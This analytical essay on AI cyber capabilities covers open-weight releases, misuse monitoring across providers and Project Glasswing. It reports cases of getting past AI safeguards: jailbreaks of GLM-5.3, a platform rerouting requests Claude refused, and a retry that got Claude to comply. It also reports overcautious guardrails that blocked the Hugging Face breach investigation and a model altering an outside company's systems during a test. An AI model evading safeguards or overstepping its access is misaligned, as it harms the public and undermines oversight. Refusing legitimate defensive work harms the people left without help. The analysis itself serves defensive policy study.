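AISI counts Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested in April, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

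Z.ai handled GLM-5.3, which it announced in mid-August, differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

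Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it did not intend the model to become so much better at exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

Z.ai published the weights on August 28. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, the license requires a safety review only of organizations that have over $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service. The requirement will therefore apply to few criminals.

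A month later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found the safeguards weak. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the published model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once.

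Two weeks of testing could do little about this. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these are not part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The third case became public on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

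The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These weaknesses do not affect it because it relies on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

At least one other company knows something about the findings. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

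### One release is enough

Let Tᵢ be the date on which holder i makes a capability available to everyone. The rest of the world gets it on the earliest of these dates, min(T₁, …, Tₙ), so restraint is a weakest-link good. Waiting another month delays access only if the holder who waits would otherwise have released first, and the delay is shorter than a month if another holder releases in the meantime.

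Release, by contrast, is best-shot, because what the public can do with open models depends on the most capable one that anybody has published. A single developer who publishes a capability both releases it and ends the withholding. If the capability does more good than harm, people want it released, and they will probably get that because only one developer has to publish it. If it does more harm than good, they want it withheld, which is a weakest-link good that any one holder can take away by publishing.

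A release makes a capability available only up to the level of what was released, so OpenAI's limits on Astra can still help against attacks beyond GLM-5.3's ability.

The number of holders can also grow without anybody breaking a promise. Another developer can build an equally capable model, perhaps without meaning to, as Z.ai's experience with exploits suggests. A developer can also find the same cryptographic weaknesses independently. Two companies found them separately, which makes a third discovery more likely, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Announcing the weaknesses may have helped others, who now know the weaknesses exist. That could be one reason for keeping the discovery dates private, since they might indicate how hard the search was.

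Nobody can take back model weights or a method of attack once they are published, so a mistaken release can go on doing harm for years. If a developer delays a release by mistake, people miss its benefits in the meantime, but the developer can end the delay at any time.

Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when a release looks good on balance. Suppose a developer thinks that publishing a model has a 90 per cent chance of doing good worth 1 a month, and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth 5 a month. Over two years, publishing at once has an expected value of 24 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 9.6. If three months of tests would show whether the model is safe, testing first and publishing only a safe model is worth 21 × 0.9 = 18.9. But if another developer publishes an equivalent model during the tests, any harm happens anyway and the tests have achieved little. So whether a developer has reason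 to wait depends on whether it trusts the others to wait too.

### The most optimistic judge

Holders who all want the best for everyone may still disagree about whether a release is wise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if any one of several people can take an action alone, and each will do so if they judge it beneficial, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Harmful actions then happen more often than if one person with the same judgment were in charge.

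Suppose that publishing a model would do net harm, with a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of that value is the truth plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer will mistakenly think that publishing is beneficial 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake rises to 58 per cent with five independent developers and 82 per cent with ten, even though none of them is more reckless than the lone developer. The highest of five estimates averages +0.16.

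The three philosophers propose that each person in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group does better than if everyone followed their own judgment. In the example, if each of the five developers published only when its estimate exceeded 0.83, the chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 16 per cent. If publishing would instead do good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still publish more than 98 per cent of the time.

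These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same test results will often make the same mistake, so five judgments may be little different from one. Consultation also reduces the number of separate judgments. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have published their cryptographic findings alone, but they consulted US officials and issued a single statement.

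GLM-5.3 fits the theory only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their most capable cyber models while Z.ai published its own, so the developer most in favor of release decided the outcome, as the theory predicts. But Z.ai also had a business to promote, and although developers can correct mistakes by comparing evidence, doing so doesn't change their interests. The theory means that when many developers could publish a model, one developer's decision to publish is poor evidence that publishing was wise, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai was wrong.

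### How far behind the open models are

The benefit of withholding a model depends on how soon somebody publishes an equivalent. To measure that delay, AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks. Somebody with a technical background and little security experience could do 18 of them, while 8 required ten or more years of security experience. AISI gave the models five attempts at each task, matched each open model with closed models that had about the same success rate, and counted the months between their release dates. It made a similar comparison on longer attacks in simulated networks.

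On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated networks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier, though AISI had fewer networks than tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

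AISI cautioned that these results could not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps it saw in April. Tests of GLM-5.3 have since partly settled that question. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 on a broader index of cyber ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results with a pattern that it had first seen among closed models in GPT-5.2.

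| Test | Open model | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Exploit attempts reported by Blanco | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview | almost 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | the best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
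| Irregular's attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.2 | about 8 months |

The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ mainly because the tests cover different skills. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but on cyber tasks overall it was only at the level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview.

The gap between Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, and the most capable models depends heavily on the test. AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it alongside US closed models whose outer safeguards were switched off. Kimi K3 executed arbitrary code, the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On AISI's simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2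 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the zero on ExploitBench as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That reassurance was short-lived, because five weeks after the two institutes published their results on July 23, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has a much better record on exploits.

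Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview therefore kept exploit-building of that quality from the general public for at most 143 days, from April 7 to August 28. The benefit was probably smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic could have sold access to the model with safeguards, and the restriction prevented only the attacks that would have got past them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may also have given some of the same help to attackers who got past its safeguards.

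When a laboratory makes a discovery with an unreleased model, its head start could be longer than the measured lag, because AISI counts the lag from the model's release. If open models matched the codebreaking ability of Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models four to seven months after December, they would do so between April and July 2027, around the time the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems. This estimate is rough, because AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks, which differ from new mathematics.

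### When nobody knows the release dates

When release dates are fixed, restraint is only as strong as its weakest contributor. If three holders will release a capability after 24 months and a fourth after 6, it is held back for 6 months, however much longer the other three wait. But holders seldom know when they will release, because they may change their minds, have the files stolen or respond to a competitor.

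Suppose instead that each holder has a constant chance of releasing in any given month, independently of the others. If holder i would release after mᵢ months on average, its monthly rate is 1/mᵢ. The rates add up, so the expected time to the first release is

E = 1 / (1/m₁ + … + 1/mₙ).

If the four holders would wait 24, 24, 24 and 6 months on average, the expected time to the first release is 3.4 months. This is shorter than even the 6-month holder's average because any of the four may release early. There is a 43 per cent chance that one of the three 24-month holders releases first.

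| Change | Expected first release | Chance that the secret lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 months | 17% |
| One patient holder never releases | 4.0 months | 22% |
| The impatient holder never releases | 8.0 months | 47% |

Restraint by a patient holder now adds something, though much less than restraint by the impatient one, and this also holds for smaller changes. Raising the impatient holder's average wait by six months delays the expected first release by 1.4 months, while doing the same for a patient holder delays it by 0.1 months. Uncertainty has turned a strict minimum into a weaker-link good. The equation for E is Cornes and Hartley's general formula with every weight equal to 1 and ρ = −1. As in their version, one zero is enough to make the result zero, so if any holder releases at once, the expected time to first release is zero, however patient the others are.

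The expected time to first release also depends on whether the holders' release dates are independent. If the same events push every holder towards release, early releases will tend to coincide. In the extreme case, all four dates move in proportion, so the impatient holder always releases first. The expected time is then 6 months, and the patient holders' restraint again adds no delay.

### What defenders lose and gain

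Z.ai objects that withholding a capability denies it to defenders. According to Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch of GLM-5.3, the company argues that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced cyber-defense tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The breach at Hugging Face gives this argument some support. Axios reports that Hugging Face staff turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails on leading US models blocked their requests for help investigating the breach.

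How much defenders lose depends on what they need. A company that wants to find unknown flaws in its own software needs a capable model, so restricting the model makes that harder. Defenders can protect against the cryptographic weaknesses without knowing the attack, because the new standards are already available. But secrecy still makes it hard for organizations to decide what to replace first, since they don't know which algorithms are weak. Official advice has not made this easier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Prince suggested assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods behind most secure web traffic,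 could be at risk.

Anthropic has published other cryptographic findings in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work than now, while the world is still choosing its new algorithms. His argument supports publishing attacks on candidates like HAWK, because engineers can reject a weak scheme before anybody depends on it. It gives less support to publishing attacks on cryptography that people already use.

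Some of the capabilities companies withhold may not be worth withholding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models like Mythos. If so, the restriction hurts defenders less than Z.ai suggests and protects the public less than Anthropic hopes.

Secrecy also concentrates power. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. Sharing this knowledge more widely would reduce the concentration, but each new recipient could leak it. Suppose 100 trusted organizations learn a secret, and each would leak it only once in 50 years on average. By the same formula, the first leak is expected after six months. Giving those organizations access to a hosted model is less risky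 than sharing the details of an attack, because the developer can monitor how they use the model and cut them off.

Withholding a capability can help defenders even if it only delays the inevitable. Anthropic never expected more than a delay from restricting Mythos Preview, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on August 27, the day before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". In their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the companies also credited AI with "giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years".

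Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of publicly linked attacks is reasonable evidence against an immediate wave of major attacks, but less than six weeks had passed since the release, and victims may never learn which model an attacker ran on private machines. It also doesn't show whether the months of preparation before the release helped.

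Delay helps only if defenders use it, and speeding up their work can help more than prolonging the secret. In the example of four holders, defenders who need six months to prepare have a 17 per cent chance of finishing before the first release. Persuading the impatient holder never to release would raise that to 47 per cent. If defenders could instead prepare in two months, their chance would be 56 per cent.

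## Watching for misuse across many providers

A developer that lets people use a capable model can still watch for misuse and cut off whoever is responsible. People call this monitoring, but they also use the word for studying past incidents to learn how misuse works, and for tracking what models can do or whether developers are following an agreement.

Watching for misuse involves several jobs that follow different aggregation rules. Catching a misuser who can choose a provider depends mostly on the least watchful provider, so it is a weaker-link good. Learning from incidents is close to summation, because a report from any company adds to what everyone knows. Tracking capabilities is closer to best-shot, because one competent evaluator can inform everyone.

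Arce and Sandler similarly class treaty enforcement, such as stopping the smuggling of endangered species, as weaker-link, and treaty verification as better-shot. A smuggler can pick the port with the laxest customs officers, whereas one good satellite can show every signatory whether a banned factory is running.

### Do misusers change provider?

AI companies' threat reports describe several cases of misuse that involved more than one company's models. The clearest is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May, one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science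 researchers in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then added a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm. The case shows that one intermediary can send dozens of customers' requests to whichever model will answer them, and the customers need not know which one did.

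OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned locally run copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI does not establish that either model was used to plan the campaign, and people could have planned it without AI.

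Other misusers use several services at once. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people, and in two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that Claude wrote the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and a third model edited pictures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked hacking group that used a relay tool to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

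OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the groups the company banned seemed to be using multiple models. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation run by an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) takes this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools, though the actor may have switched from one to the other.

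Some people who misuse AI accept restrictions to stay with a provider they prefer. Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help. A criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access. Leading closed models evidently still attract people who could instead run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can watch them.

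These cases show that some misusers move, but not what share of them do. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical. Its broader analysis covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all on Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

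The reports may also contain too many people who use two monitored services, because they give investigators two chances to notice.

Companies also cannot monitor an operation once it leaves their service. OpenAI banned a group that was researching how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, but could not tell whether the group went ahead. Google found criminals with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It was highly confident that they had used an AI model to develop the exploit, and it did not believe the model was Gemini, but it could not say which model it was. If the criminals used another company's hosted model, that company's monitoring may have missed it, and if they ran a private copy of an open model, nobody was monitoring its use.

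### How much the least watchful provider matters

Suppose misusers can choose among five equally popular providers. Four providers detect 90 per cent of the misuse on their services and the fifth detects 10 per cent. The providers catch (4 × 0.90 + 0.10) / 5, or 74 per cent, of the misusers who do not look for the weakest detection. Those who do look for it all go to the fifth provider, which catches 10 per cent of them. If half of all misusers look for the weakest detection, the providers catch 42 per cent overall.

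| Change | Share caught if nobody shops around | Share caught if half shop around |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 42% |
| The fifth provider goes from 10% to 20% | 76% | 48% |
| One of the other four goes from 90% to 100% | 76% | 43% |
| All of the other four go from 90% to 100% | 82% | 46% |

If half of misusers shop around for the provider least likely to catch them, a modest improvement at the weakest of five providers raises overall detection more than perfect detection at the other four. Overall detection is the sum of the providers' contributions if no one shops around, and a ten-point improvement then adds the same amount at any provider.

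Fewer people may look for a provider with lax monitoring than for one with lax refusals, because lax monitoring is harder to detect. Anyone can find out whether a model refuses a request by making it, but a provider can investigate misuse quietly before it bans anybody. Companies that keep their detection methods secret may therefore gain some protection, because misusers don't know how those methods work, although an intermediary with many customers will learn faster than any single customer would.

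If an operation uses several providers at once, the outcome depends on whether they share what they find. Suppose it relies on two services, one with a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and the other with a 10 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, at least one provider detects it 91 per cent of the time. The operation loses both services in all of those cases if the providers share what they find and both act on it, but only 9 per cent of the time if they don't share. Sharing lets the more watchful provider protect the other, which moves protection against misuse most of the way from a weakest-link good to a best-shot good.

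Companies already do some of this. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic also passed details of the dating scam to the companies whose other models the studio had used. The scam was hard for any one company to recognize because the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary roleplay, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the apps made money. The 91 per cent figure depends on each provider seeing enough to judge, which is less likely when an operation divides its work among providers.

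### The comparison with DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for longer. When a customer sends in a genetic sequence, the company checks whether it matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common screening protocol. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

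That 80 per cent share is a better measure of protection against careless customers than against malicious ones. Suppose that members stop 90 per cent of dangerous orders and other companies stop none. If customers choose companies in proportion to capacity, screening stops 72 per cent of dangerous orders. But screening stops none of the orders from a customer who deliberately chooses a company that does not screen, even if members have 95 per cent of the market.

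At the start of 2026, no general law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required every DNA provider to screen. The British government issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In the same year, the US government adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from providers that screen, but an executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, and US senators introduced a bill in early 2026 that would also require it.

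A condition on research funding binds the buyers who are least likely to be dangerous. It protects against the others only if the laxest companies start screening to win publicly funded customers. A legal duty on sellers directly raises standards at the laxest companies, but only at those the law covers. Even so, DNA companies have an advantage over developers of open-weight models, because they have to make and ship every order.

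### False alarms and privacy

The fifth provider in the example could catch more misusers by flagging more of its users, but most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Suppose it has a million users, including 100 misusers, and its new system flags 90 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. Somebody will then have to read flagged users' private conversations to find out which flags are right.

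A single request often gives investigators little evidence of misuse. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. It therefore looks for patterns in how people behave over time, which should reduce false alarms but requires more information about each user. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, so a filter that reacted to the wording of scam messages could easily flag more potential victims than criminals.

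Misuse is also hard to identify in biology. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Two other researchers were using Claude to design new toxins, mainly in the hope of finding medicines, and Anthropic had designed its classifier to allow most of their work. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such fields. It wants to limit its most advanced biological capabilities to vetted users and retain some data to investigate misuse.

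Honest researchers would then have to identify themselves and leave records of unpublished work with an AI company. The virology platform hid its content by using a service that stored no data, but many businesses have legitimate reasons to want such a service. If closed providers stored all data, some of these customers would move to private copies of open models, leaving the providers with more information about a smaller share of AI use.

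When companies share warnings about users, they can also spread mistakes. Suppose five providers each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent users, independently, and all five ban anyone flagged by any one of them. About 5 per cent of innocent people who use all five will lose access to every one. Stolen accounts make such mistakes more likely. One hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, blending in with the legitimate owners' traffic. Companies can limit the damage by treating another firm's warning as a lead and investigating for themselves, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's tip about Kenya. Banks face a similar trade-off under money-laundering rules.

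### Adding up incident reports

Companies can learn from each other's cases without exchanging customers' names, because a description of how an operation worked helps even a provider that the operation never used. Suppose that each of five companies has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a new tactic in a given month, and publishes whatever it notices. The chance that the tactic becomes public that month is 30 per cent with one company and 83 per cent with all five. If any one of the five stops publishing, the chance falls to 76 per cent. As in the summation example in the first section, each company adds to the total, though in practice companies with more users will usually have more to report and so contribute more.

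OpenAI was able to connect the influence operation of 2025 with its own earlier case because Anthropic had published a detailed account. But reports add up properly only if companies describe the same behavior in the same way. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using a standard framework for security analysts. Every observation fit a category, but the framework had no labels for the behaviors that distinguished the most dangerous actors. Until analysts agree on labels for those behaviors, two companies could describe the same new tactic without anyone noticing.

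Companies are likely to report too few cases of misuse because they can free ride on each other's reports, especially since publishing a case can expose a company's own failures. Anthropic admits, for example, that Claude refused to help a Chinese security operation with a surveillance report but complied when the user asked again. Legal duties to report incidents can make up part of the shortfall.

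| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm, or injury or death from loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
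| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2, 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |

These laws would cover few of the cases in the companies' threat reports. The dating scam and the campaign against Takaichi would not count as critical safety incidents in California, because they killed and injured nobody. (The European definition is broader, since it also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.) The laws mostly require reports of disasters, but the threat reports mostly describe operations that a company stopped or that achieved little. Such operations are far more common than disasters, and other companies can learn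 from them before anyone is badly hurt.

The reports' usefulness also depends on who can read them. Developers send theirs to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them out of public records and is due to publish anonymized summaries from 2027. The reports help other developers only if the office passes on the useful parts. Developers also have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Its members are large US companies, so the agreement doesn't cover Z.ai and the other Chinese developers of leading open models.

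### Tracking what models can do

One good evaluator can do much of the capability tracking. AISI has measured the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. After it published its estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models, any government, hospital or rival developer could plan around that figure without repeating the tests. A second evaluator still adds something, though less. CAISI's tests of the same model showed that it refused most openly malicious requests, which nobody could have learned from AISI's results. Capability tracking is therefore better-shot rather than strictly best-shot.

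Arce and Sandler give an example that fits two such evaluators. Each player can contribute up to two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If one player contributes two units and the other contributes none, each receives a benefit of 7. A third unit, from the second player, raises the benefit to 9, and a fourth raises it to 10. In one equilibrium, the first player contributes two units and ends up with 3, while the second contributes nothing and gets 7. In another, the second player contributes one unit and still ends up with 7, but the first now gets 5. The second evaluator loses nothing by contributing one unit, so a small grant might be enough to persuade it.

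An evaluator can track only the models it can test. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can examine the model. Before release, evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test any model, open or closed. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary pre-release review apparently left out open-weight models as of August. He objects that Meta would not have to submit Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it planned to publish, even though the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test.

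A review of an open model can measure its abilities as well as its safeguards, and knowing those abilities remains useful after users strip the safeguards out. The usual objection is that removable safeguards make such a review pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but the value of measuring abilities is a better answer, at least for tracking. Timing matters more for open models than for closed ones. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability only after the weights are public, the finding can help defenders prepare but comes too late to inform the decision to publish.

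Verifying an agreement among developers has the same limit. If five laboratories promise not to train a certain kind of model and inspectors can enter only four of them, more thorough inspections at those four will not show what the fifth is doing. A single inspectorate can serve everyone only if it can see into every laboratory, and any laboratory or its government can refuse it entry. Verification is therefore better-shot in the inspectors' skill and weakest-link in access, unless inspectors find a way to check from outside, as satellites can with factories.

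## Fixing software flaws and sharing safety research: where efforts add up

A developer with weak refusals can undo some of the protection that other developers' refusals provide, but not someone else's repair to a web browser. Software repair and much of the research on making AI systems behave well are closer to the summation and best-shot rules. The main danger is that too few people do or fund the work.

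### Project Glasswing and its critics

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations use the restricted Mythos Preview for defense. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Access also went to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including power, water and healthcare organizations, in over 15 countries.

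Anthropic reported in a May update on the project that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Outsiders can follow only this part of the search, through a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) shared the dashboard's May figures for reports and patches with a security mailing list.

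| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

(Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals, so the two columns are not exactly comparable.)

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can later check that the details match the hash, but it doesn't help outsiders judge today whether a flaw is serious.

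In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, so both understate the project's results.

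VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before anyone could exploit them.

The most careful outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure the ability to build exploits. Epoch AI had no comparable test for finding flaws, so it looked at 21 organizations' published flaws. The number of serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

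Epoch AI could not tell how much of that jump came from a better model and how much from a surge in spending on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. If spending explains much of the jump, defenders without access to a restricted model can still contribute a lot by searching with ordinary ones.

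### Four stages with different rules

A flaw stops being dangerous only after somebody has found it, checked that it is real, repaired it and installed the repair.

Efforts to find and fix flaws come close to adding up, because it makes no difference which defender finds which flaw. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of discovering each one, the attacker has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 84 per cent if defenders fix ten flaws, and to 18 per cent if they fix 90. Fixing the last ten flaws reduces the attacker's chance about six times as much as fixing the first ten, so a few fixes add little safety to a program that still has many flaws. Anthropic's 629 patches come to less than one for each of the 680 projects that received reports.

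Efforts add up less well when searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck cites 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger to suggest that others are finding flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The figure therefore measures how often Claude's search repeated itself, and is weak evidence about overlap with other people's searches.

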